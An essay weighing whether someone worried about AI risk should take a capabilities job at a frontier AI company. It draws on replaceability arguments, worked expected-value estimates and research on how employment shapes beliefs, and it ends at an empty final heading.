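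Glover dealt separately with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded, in what he called the principle of divisibility, that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has caused a hundredth of it rather than none.

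Suppose that 1,000 researchers together bring dangerous AI forward by a year. Each of them takes away about nine hours of the time left to make it safe. Nobody would notice nine hours, but if losing the year matters, so does losing a thousandth of it. Safety researchers may either finish in time or not, in which case nine hours would either decide the outcome or change nothing, like a vote in an election. But nobody knows where the deadline falls, so losing nine hours has a small chance of making them miss it, and the expected harm is about the same.

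None of this answers the weapons scientist's argument that his replacement would do all the same harm, and neither does asking "what if everyone did that?" Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of an act has to include its circumstances. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change.

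Glover thought it more promising to look at side effects. The scientist could look for useful research elsewhere, which the other applicants might not bother to do. If he refuses on principle, he slightly damages the reputation of weapons research, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job only complains about the lack of work. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. For an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, taking the job might still be best on balance.

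Glover also described *spirals*, in which each person's choice affects how many others choose the same way. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, and so attracts more votes. Refusals could spread similarly among AI researchers, so an early refusal might do more good than it first appears to. But he warned that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so the engineer can't reliably estimate this effect.

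### Comparing yourself with your replacement

William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied replaceability to choosing a career. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one more life a week by taking the job. MacAskill argued that she would usually do more good by taking a highly paid job and giving most of her salary away, because the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little.

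He thought this could be true even in an industry that does harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she has no reason to expect to cause more carbon emissions than the person who would have had the job instead, and she may cause fewer. Nobody is worse off because of her choice, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He did not extend the argument to what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp.

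MacAskill found it harder to defend a trader whose wheat speculation makes food prices less stable for poor people. Her trades would hurt different people from her replacement's, so some of them could complain that they would not have been harmed if she had turned the job down. He thought she could still be right to take it if she did less harm than her replacement, or if she did not intend the harm and her donations did far more good. The AI engineer's case is closer to Sophie's at the petrochemical company, because human extinction would kill the same people whoever had trained the model.

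MacAskill supported his view with the case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill asks anyone who thinks working for an immoral organisation is always wrong to explain why people admire Schindler. But Schindler did less harm than a replacement would have because he did the job badly. An engineer who wants career capital from a capabilities role can't copy him, because she needs her managers to think she is excellent, and doing the job better both teaches her more and speeds up AI more.

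A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog argues, in reply to MacAskill, that the harm people do while earning can exceed anything their donations repair. It quotes a man called Allen, who says he spent more than thirty years on Wall Street. He asked how much everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage, and answered, "More than they have ever made." If he is right, the average person in that business did more harm than they could have repaired by donating everything they earned. MacAskill could still reply that any one of them would have changed very little by staying away, as long as others were ready to take their place. The post also makes the good point that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for harm they do alongside others.

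### Would someone else really do it?

80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea of replaceability and then partly retreated from it. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says that people who are well suited to a job are probably not very replaceable in it. It suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. That is sensible, although a recruiter who wants to hire a candidate has an obvious reason to exaggerate how hard she would be to replace.

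80,000 Hours rejects the claim that taking a harmful job at a frontier AI company makes no difference because so many people apply. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is evidence that the person chosen would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. The charity adds that high salaries and rapid hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so one more capable person increases the total work they do.

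High pay alone doesn't prove that the job would stay empty without her, since a company willing to pay so much for an engineer would presumably search hard for another. But it might well find one at a rival developer, which would then have a vacancy of its own. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a person and one replacement because in reality a whole chain of people change jobs.

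Suppose the engineer accepts the job. Ben, who would otherwise have had it, takes a post at a rival AI company that would have gone to Carla, so Carla writes software for a bank instead. Frontier AI has therefore gained the engineer and lost Carla, not Ben. If Carla is a much weaker researcher than Ben, the engineer adds more to the field than a comparison with Ben would suggest. If the companies are so short of talent that the rival hires both Ben and Carla, nobody leaves the field, and the engineer adds all of her work to it.

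A gifted applicant for a safety role is also hard to replace if the field is short of talent, so most of the good she does there is due to her. She can't assume she is harder to replace in safety work than in capabilities work unless she has reason to think safety jobs attract fewer good applicants.

80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to estimate to be given much weight. But ignoring replaceability doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that nobody else would have taken the job. 80,000 Hours also thinks common-sense morality tells people not to do work they believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it, though Glover would have disagreed with this.

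### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

The effect of refusing a job also depends on what the replacement is like. In 1776 Adam Smith suggested that actors and opera singers earned so much because people thought their work disreputable, which kept others away. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether modern jobs seen as immoral also pay more, and whether the people who accept them care less about acting immorally.

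Researchers began by comparing nearly 33,000 survey responses about pay in Switzerland between 2010 and 2016 with 177 students' ratings of how moral various industries were. The industries included weapons manufacturing, tobacco, banking and gambling. After adjusting for differences such as age, experience, management duties and the size of the industry, they found that pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary) increase in perceived immorality.

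The researchers had picked those industries themselves, so they asked assistants who did not know the purpose of the study to choose 50 more. The premium was then 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from 303 members of the public. These results are correlations, and disreputable industries may have other drawbacks that employers have to pay for.

A laboratory experiment by Schneider and colleagues removed that problem. Participants in groups of six named the wages they wanted and competed for work over 15 rounds. Those hired advised a stranger on which of ten options to choose. Nine earned the stranger one Swiss franc and added the cost of one child's malaria treatment to a donation to UNICEF. The tenth earned the stranger nothing and reduced the donation by the cost of one treatment. One version of the job required workers to recommend a good option, while the other required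 them to recommend the harmful one and say it would save the most children. Everyone in the group could see a photograph of each person who had accepted the job.

The dishonest job persistently paid more than the honest one. Before the experiment, a dice game measured how willing each person was to lie for money at someone else's expense. Those more willing to lie got more of the dishonest work, but no more of the honest work. In a separate survey, they were also more willing to work in real industries that other people considered immoral.

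A second experiment closely resembled George's choice. The researchers fixed the number of workers hired, so nobody could reduce it by refusing, but anyone hired for the harmful job could give up some money to make it less harmful. Someone who cared only about results should have competed as eagerly for this job as for a beneficial one. The people with the strongest moral concerns still competed less eagerly for it, apparently because they did not want to be involved. Williams might have sympathised, but their reluctance shows that people refuse such work even when refusing achieves nothing, so a conscientious person's refusal is weak evidence that refusing helps.

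The harmful job had attracted people with fewer scruples, yet they reduced its harm more often than people in the beneficial job increased its benefit, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the harmful job's higher pay meant they could better afford to be generous, and there is some evidence for this explanation. They may also have wanted to make up for what they were doing.

For the engineer, this suggests that a post she refuses will probably go to someone less troubled by it, which supports the case for joining, though that person might still do something about the danger. But everyone in the experiment knew that the bad advice did harm, whereas most applicants to an AI company probably don't think they would be doing harm. Her replacement might be as conscientious as she is but put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and so, unlike the workers in the experiment, see no harm to make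 up for.

If conscientious people's refusals raise the pay for a job, those who accept it gain from their sacrifice. Glover thought it unfair to benefit from other people's efforts only if this makes things harder for them. Someone who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote creates no extra work for other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, replies that people who care about fairness object to shirking whether or not it burdens anyone. They could object in the same way to an engineer who earned more because her friends had refused the job.

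### Taking a harmful job to learn from it

An engineer could accept that a capabilities role does harm and still take it for what it would teach her. She might spend two years training large models, then bring her skills and connections to a safety team, an independent testing group or a government. 80,000 Hours thinks that, early in a career, career capital can matter more than immediate effects, because junior staff usually achieve little.

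For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied. One wished the companies would slow down, but thought a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their work did harm. This adviser made an exception for jobs such as raising money for a company or publicising its results, which can speed up AI a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety. Another leaned towards taking a capabilities role to learn, but only for people who stayed friends with others worried about AI and kept reading about the risk.

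Others thought lost time outweighed any such benefit. One imagined that the alignment problem would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and that the world would survive for only five years after AGI arrived. Five years with AGI would solve half the problem, so the other half would require ten years of work beforehand. On these figures, each year by which capabilities research brings AGI forward leaves 5% of the problem unsolved. The example depends on researchers being able to do a lot of useful work before AGI arrives, which people who favour joining the companies often doubt.

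Another adviser told readers to learn at companies that neither push the frontier nor publish their methods. 80,000 Hours also mentions companies that build AI products, such as medical tools, without helping to develop more powerful general systems. An engineer who could learn most of what she needs at one of these companies would have little reason to accept the harm of working at a frontier company.

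An employee could also do less harm by choosing her work carefully inside a frontier company. One of the eleven advisers was most worried about research that makes training large models more efficient, and said people should generally avoid it even if they would learn a lot. This adviser thought students need not worry, because few student projects end up mattering. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that training ever larger models speeds up AI the most. Adjusting finished models and building applications probably speed it up less, although good products attract investment that later pays for larger models.

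A few people doubt that accelerating AI research is harmful. They argue that if research slowed while computer hardware kept improving, researchers could later use the spare computing power to make very fast progress, leaving people less time to adapt to each new system. OpenAI has argued similarly for developing AI quickly and releasing it in stages. 80,000 Hours takes the general argument seriously but doubts OpenAI's sincerity, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also trying to increase the supply of computing power. An engineer who accepted the argument would estimate less harm from a capabilities role, and perhaps none.

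80,000 Hours is wary of taking a harmful job for its career capital, because people could justify unethical behaviour in the same way, but it doesn't rule it out. This is riskier than taking such a job in order to donate, which MacAskill defends. A donor can start giving in her first month, and MacAskill suggests that she could sign a deed that legally obliges her to continue. An engineer who takes the job to prepare for safety work does the harm straight away, and nothing obliges her to do the safety work later.

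### One part in 6,000

One of the anonymous advisers tried to quantify the harm, in an answer that 80,000 Hours also quotes in its career review. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more researcher would increase the field by only 1/6,000, while a worried person who learned the field and became influential might do much more for safety.

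The comparison is more persuasive if safety is a small field. If it has, say, 300 researchers, one more would add 1/300, a proportion twenty times as large. But a smaller share of the harm can still outweigh a larger share of the good if the total harm is large enough. Suppose that everyone working on capabilities together raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One engineer's 1/6,000 share would be about 13,000 deaths, and she would be making the bandits' mistake if she dismissed it as tiny.

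The figure is also an average, but the engineer needs to know what would change if she joined. One more researcher usually adds less than the average, because others have already found the easiest ideas and the newcomer shares the same computing power. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people make twice as much progress, one person added to 6,000 speeds up the field by only about 1/12,000.

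At a leading company, though, her share could be much larger than a count of conference authors suggests, because many people who publish at NeurIPS work on problems that have little to do with building the most powerful models. Suppose that 2,000 researchers at a few companies account for 80% of the progress towards dangerous systems. Each then accounts for 1/2,500 of it on average and, with the same diminishing returns, one more researcher would speed up the field by about 1/5,000. This is close to the adviser's figure, but an engineer ten times as productive as a typical colleague would speed up the field by about 1/500.

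The estimate also doesn't allow for replaceability. If the engineer takes the job of someone who then leaves AI research, the field doesn't grow, and she adds only the difference between her contribution and that person's. But the adviser's reasoning applies equally to everyone in the engineer's position. If it persuaded 600 worried people to take capabilities roles, and they replaced nobody, the field would grow by a tenth.

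The adviser also acknowledged assuming that bringing AI forward at that time would do little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed when the most dangerous systems arrived. That answer is at least three years old, since 80,000 Hours used the replies in a review it published in June 2023. If the dangerous period is now closer, losing an hour today probably does more harm than losing one then, and a newcomer has less time to become influential.

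### A worked example

The engineer can see how much depends on these assumptions by putting numbers on them. Suppose that in a capabilities role she would do 10 units of harm a year, while whoever took the job instead would do 8. She plans to stay for two years and then move into safety work, where her experience would let her do an extra 3 units of good a year for five years. But people who intend to switch often don't, because they get promoted, enjoy the work or stop worrying about the danger. She puts her own chance of switching at 40%, so the expected good is 3 × 5 × 0.4, or 6 units.

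If the company would certainly hire someone else, her choice adds only 2 units of harm a year, or 4 over two years, and the plan does 2 units more good than harm. If there is only a 50% chance that it would hire someone else, the expected harm from a replacement falls from 8 units a year to 4. She adds 6 units of harm a year, or 12 over two years, and the plan does 6 units more harm than good. The plan breaks even if the chance that someone else would take the job is 87.5%.

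| Chance the company would hire someone else | Harm added in two years | Balance with five useful years afterwards | Balance with two useful years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | +2 | −1.6 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 12 | −6 | −9.6 |

In the last column, she has only two years to use her experience, because dangerous AI arrives sooner or the experience becomes useless sooner. The expected good falls to 2.4 units, and the job does more harm than good even if the company would certainly have hired someone else. Being more determined to leave could make up for this, but it would be difficult, since she would need a 67% chance of switching to break even in that case.

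The sums also make the plan look better than it is, because they count a replacement for the harmful job but not for the safety job. If another person would have done 2 of her 3 units of good, she adds only 1 unit a year. Over five years, with the same 40% chance of switching, her expected good is 2 units, less than the 4 units of harm she does even in the best case. To favour the plan, she has to believe that she is easy to replace in the capabilities role but hard to replace in the safety role. This could be true if the first job needs ordinary programming skill and the second needs an unusual combination of technical experience and concern about the risk.

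She should also compare the plan with other ways of learning. Suppose that two years at a company outside the frontier would give her experience worth only 2 units of good a year, but that she would be 60% likely to move into safety afterwards, because nobody there would offer her very high pay to stay. The expected good over five years is 6 units, the same as for the frontier job, without the harm.

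All these numbers are invented, and no one can reliably weigh harm against good. But the example shows which facts she needs. A company might tell her how many good candidates it turned away the last time it filled a similar post, and former employees might tell her how many of their colleagues who planned to move into safety did so.

### How AI itself changes the estimate

Several of these numbers are changing because AI systems now do part of the engineer's work. If the company couldn't hire her, it might give some of her tasks to a model. That would make her easier to replace than someone in the same job a few years ago, so she would do less harm by accepting than that person did.

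But a researcher who directs many AI systems may achieve far more than she could alone, so the gap between a good researcher and the next best could widen. If the engineer now does 30 units of harm a year and her replacement would do 20, she adds 20 units over two years, even if the company would certainly have hired him. Which effect is larger probably depends on the job. A model can more easily replace someone who writes routine code than someone who decides which experiments are worth running, and the second kind of job teaches people more.

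Forecasts of when the dangerous period will come still differ widely. Some people at the companies expect AI systems to do most AI research within a few years, while other forecasters think human-level AI is decades away. An engineer who can't tell who is right could average over the possibilities. If she thinks two useful years and five useful years are equally likely, she can expect to do 4.2 units of good, barely more than the 4 units of harm she adds if the company would certainly hire someone else.

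Expecting AI to develop slowly favours taking the job, as long as what she learns stays useful. Over twenty useful years, the expected good would be 24 units, which outweighs even the 12 units of harm she adds if there is only a half chance that someone else would have filled the job. But AI systems may soon train models better than people who learned to do it by hand. If her experience loses a fifth of its remaining value each year, twenty years are worth only about 5.9 units, and five years about 4. So even someone who expects AI to develop slowly has little reason to take a harmful job for skills that will soon be out of date.

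If short forecasts are right, people also have less time to become influential, which one of the anonymous advisers counted among the drawbacks of faster progress. This is a reason for people to use whatever career capital they already have. An engineer who already has an offer of a safety role and expects only two or three useful years would waste most of them by first training for it in a capabilities role.

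Some of what she gains would keep its value longer than the rest. Knowledge of a particular training method might be useless within a year, but colleagues who trust her may still answer her calls long after that. Understanding how a company decides to release a model could help a regulator even if AI systems wrote all the code. Savings last longest, and two years' pay at a frontier company could support her through many years of independent safety research, or pay other people to do it, if she still wanted to spend the money that way.

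## Whether the job changes what employees believe

An engineer who plans to spend her savings on safety research in ten years assumes she will still think it worth funding. Her years at the company might change her mind, for the worse or for the better.

Three processes could lead most of a company's staff to approve of what it does. In *selection*, people who already approve take the jobs, and people who disapprove stay away or leave. In *influence*, the job changes people's minds for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as money, friendship or the pain of admitting a mistake. In *learning*, the job changes their minds because they see good evidence that outsiders lack. Only influence threatens the engineer's judgement, since learning would improve it and selection would leave it unchanged.

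### Telling them apart

Suppose independent researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% on average, and the company's staff put it at 4%. A survey taken on a single day can't explain the difference. It would help to know what the staff thought when they applied, and what independent researchers would think if they saw the company's internal evidence.

| Cause of the gap | Staff when they applied | Staff two years later | Independent researchers shown the internal evidence |
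|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Influence | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Learning | 10% | 4% | 4% |

Real staff would show some mixture of these. Comparing companies would also help separate learning from influence. Learning about AI should bring the views of staff at different companies closer together, whereas influence could leave each group convinced that its own employer is the responsible one.

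Anyone who ran such a study would have to track the people who leave. Suppose a company hires 100 engineers, half of whom put the risk at 30% and half at 10%, for an average of 20%. If 30 of the more worried engineers resign within two years, the average among those who remain falls to about 16%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The study would also need a comparison group, perhaps people who turned down offers, because news about AI changes everyone's estimates.

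No published study appears to have followed the same people from before they joined an AI company until after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the same people before and after, but they were the audience at a Harvard event, not AI company employees. It does show how strong selection can be. Before the event, the typical audience member put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 typically said 5%. Differences in wording and timing may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction risk are probably more worried than most.

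### Fifteen minutes of arguing for a side

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning people to sides at random, which no employer does. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. In each round the organisers announced a motion, for example that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement, and assigned each team at random to defend or attack it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that certain relevant statements were true, predicted which side would win the same debate in other rooms, and divided some money between charities. They could win cash prizes for accurate answers.

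Fifteen minutes was enough to change what debaters believed. They rated facts that suited their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also put their side's chance of winning in other rooms about 6 points higher. The effect on donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The two effects on beliefs were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. If 100 people were ranked by how strongly they believed something, a shift of that size would move a person in the middle past about ten others.

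The hour of debate that followed did not clearly narrow either gap, although the debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues checked again the next day at two competitions and found about four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs that they had measured just after the debate.

These effects are about a fifth as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments. Journals prefer striking results, and laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easily swayed. When other researchers repeated a well-known 1995 experiment in which pairs of people bargained over a fictitious lawsuit, they found the same bias at about half its original size.

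Psychologists have often explained such changes by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and a colleague paid people to tell someone else that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who weren't asked to lie. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher, supposedly because the money was reason enough to lie. By that reasoning, golden handcuffs might even protect the engineer's judgement, since she could admit that she was there for the money and wouldn't need to believe in the company.

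But this theory has not replicated well. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories wrote essays, some of them against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than people who feel they have no choice, but the study did not find this difference. Both groups moved towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. So arguing for a view seems to make people believe it more, whether or not they feel they had a choice.

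How the job changes the engineer's beliefs depends a great deal on what the company asks her to argue. If she writes the document explaining why a model is safe to release, she is in much the same position as a debater defending a motion. If her job is to break the model and report how she did it, she may come to think it more dangerous than it is. The company as a whole could still become more confident in its plans. Debaters whose private beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher marks, and a company may likewise promote people who defend its plans convincingly, many of whom will sincerely believe in those plans.

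Nobody knows whether four years of this would change an engineer's beliefs much more than 15 minutes would. She has far more at stake than a debater, and her colleagues repeat the same case to her every day. But she also has expert knowledge and opinions of her own, while most debaters were arguing about topics they had not prepared. Debaters with more years of practice showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about the strength of their side's case. An experienced engineer might likewise judge a test result fairly and still overrate the company's reasons for carrying on.

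### Money and ownership

Schwardmann and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe an experiment in which Chen and Gesche asked 99 people to give financial advice and offered some of them a commission for recommending one particular asset. Those offered the commission were 17 percentage points more likely to choose that asset for themselves, even though their own earnings depended on the choice. They had apparently come to believe their own recommendation.

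The review also mentions a natural experiment that more closely resembles a grant of shares. Di Tella and colleagues studied squatters, some of whom had gained legal title to their land for reasons that had almost nothing to do with their opinions. The new owners came to view free markets more favourably. Shares in an AI company might have a similar effect on views about AI, but no one seems to have tested this.

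*Priors and Desires*, a theoretical paper in economics, models people's beliefs as shifting with what they stand to gain if one thing rather than another turns out to be true. Adding the same amount to the payoff in every case doesn't affect beliefs. In the paper's theory, then, a salary that is the same whether or not the company's models prove dangerous won't distort the engineer's view of them, however large it is. Equity will, because it is worth far more if the models prove safe enough to sell. In practice, even a salary depends on the company's survival, so it may distort her view too.

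Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when organisations test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers drew on more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60 out of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

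Sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports a similar pattern in animal experiments. The independent studies measured larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. If AI companies behave similarly, an outsider should trust the measurements in a safety report more than the interpretation of them.

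In the earlier invented example, the expert with a stake also happened to call about 1.27 times as many projects safe as the independent expert did. The match doesn't confirm the example, because manufacturers may run trials on drugs they already have reason to think will work. The medical evidence also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, because a company can get favourable studies by choosing what to compare and what to publish, even if every scientist it employs is clear-headed.

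The bias seems to grow as a company becomes more involved. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly. Results also favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with at least one industry author, compared with 79% of those without one. This is some support for letting independent bodies help pay for and run the tests of frontier models.

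### Years already spent

People may also defend a project because of what they have put into it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) charged 60 people buying theatre season tickets either the full price of $15 or an unexpectedly discounted price. Over the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays each, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. They had all wanted the tickets at full price, so the difference seems to come from the money already spent. There was no clear difference in the second half.

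Barry Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied escalation of commitment by asking 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money. Some chose which of a firm's two divisions should receive the first $10 million, and others read that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then divided another $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million of the new money, while those who had inherited the decision gave it about $9 million.

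Later work mostly supports both findings. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the research on escalation and found that people tend to persist more when they have spent more and when the original decision was theirs. But the effect of spending more doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water disinfectant to about a thousand households in Zambia and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to a price. Households that paid more were no more likely to use it.

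Staw's result suggests that a company's founders and senior managers would find it harder than the engineer to think that building frontier models was wrong, at least at first, because they made that decision and she would be inheriting it. After several years she would have made many decisions of her own, such as approving a release or persuading a friend to join, and would find it harder to think that those were wrong.

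Sunk costs don't explain everything that keeps people at these companies. An employee who stays another year so that her shares vest is responding to a future payment, which may be rational. Sunk costs would explain why someone stays, and keeps defending the company, after she has earned all the money she needs.

### Choosing to feel safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled how a dangerous job might change what workers believe. They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they adopt it. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an article from the free-market think tank FEE, describes the first part of their account, in which higher pay attracts workers to hazardous jobs. Once there, the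 workers would rather not be afraid, so they come to believe that the work is safe. When protective equipment becomes available, they see no reason to use it.

Suppose a worker in a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an injury that would be as bad for her as losing $100,000. Her expected loss is $1,000 a year. If she is aware of the danger, her fear is as bad for her as losing another $500. In the second year, a mask that prevents the injury becomes available for $600.

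If she sees the danger clearly, she loses $1,500 in the first year and spends $600 on the mask in the second, or $2,100 in total. If she persuades herself that the job is safe, she avoids the fear but doesn't buy the mask, so she loses $1,000 each year, or $2,000 in total. The false belief leaves her $100 better off. If the fear had cost her only $300, she would have done better with the accurate belief. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws can help such workers. If the law made her buy the mask, she could keep her false belief in the first year and still be protected in the second, and her total loss would be $1,600.

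The model predicts only that people will tend to drift towards comforting beliefs when being wrong does them little harm, not that anyone decides what to believe by doing a sum like this. This is more worrying for an AI company than for a chemical plant, because a chemical worker who is wrong about the danger suffers the harm herself. Suppose that by seeing the danger clearly, and objecting in time, the AI engineer would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. But if she values her own life at $10 million, her own share of the benefit is worth $10. Almost any amount of anxiety or guilt would outweigh that, so on these assumptions a purely selfish engineer would choose not to see the danger, though one who cares about strangers would have a much stronger reason to look.

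Evidence from actual workers suggests they judge danger better than the model implies. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) cites earlier research by Viscusi, which found that workers' beliefs about danger broadly followed the real risks in their industries. On this view, people take a job with an imperfect idea of its hazards, learn more by doing it, and resign if it turns out to be bad enough. But a chemical worker can learn from colleagues' burns and coughs, whereas the engineer has no earlier extinction to learn from, though they can watch for smaller failures, such as an AI model breaking out of a test.

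### Researchers inside and outside the companies

On the whole, researchers who build AI don't dismiss the risk, which is some evidence that working on it doesn't make people complacent. The latest large survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18%.

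In the previous edition, from 2023, the median answer to the same kind of question was 5% and the mean was 16%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of that edition, reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median doubled between the two editions, but they surveyed different people and used several versions of the question, so the increase does not show that anyone became more worried.

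Critics doubt that such surveys represent the field. About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest edition did not answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 edition because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Another complaint is that only a handful of people were asked the extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of them, but that figure excludes people who, like Dietterich, did not take the survey.

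According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in industry, universities and government an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not the main answer. The surveys are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about something that is happening now.

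These headline figures combine everyone, but the engineer needs to compare people at the companies with people elsewhere. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closest. It describes interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The university researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do.

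All three causes could explain that difference. People who expect explosive growth have more reason to join a company that might bring it about. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know something professors don't. They also spend their days among colleagues who expect to change the world, and it is flattering to believe that your work is the most important there has ever been. But expecting AI to improve itself very quickly is a reason to fear it more, so on this question working at a company goes with taking the danger more seriously. The interviews covered only 25 people, none of them chosen at random, so they can't support much more than that.

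### What ordinary staff think

Public statements come mostly from executives and safety researchers, who may not be typical employees. In an online discussion of why AI companies carry on despite the risk, an OpenAI employee described colleagues who care about their pay, their families and whether the work is interesting, but have no strong opinion about where it will lead. The same employee thought selection was very real at OpenAI, since many people who fear extinction refuse to join, and those who care most often become stressed and leave. If so, a company's staff could look untroubled even if nobody had been silenced or had their mind changed.

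Someone at another frontier developer had nearly the opposite impression, writing that people who know more about the technology generally become more worried. This person also noticed that junior staff talk about extinction more than executives do, and that companies mention it less as they grow and commercial pressure increases. These are two people's impressions of different workplaces, and both could be accurate.

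NASA employees' beliefs about the space shuttle's risk can be checked against its record. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. The engineers were roughly right, even though they had also invested their careers in the shuttle. Something more specific than working at NASA misled the managers, perhaps their responsibility for budgets and launch dates or their distance from the hardware. An engineer considering a job might learn more about a company by comparing its technical staff's risk estimates with its managers' than by averaging everyone's.

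### Insiders who think the risk is high

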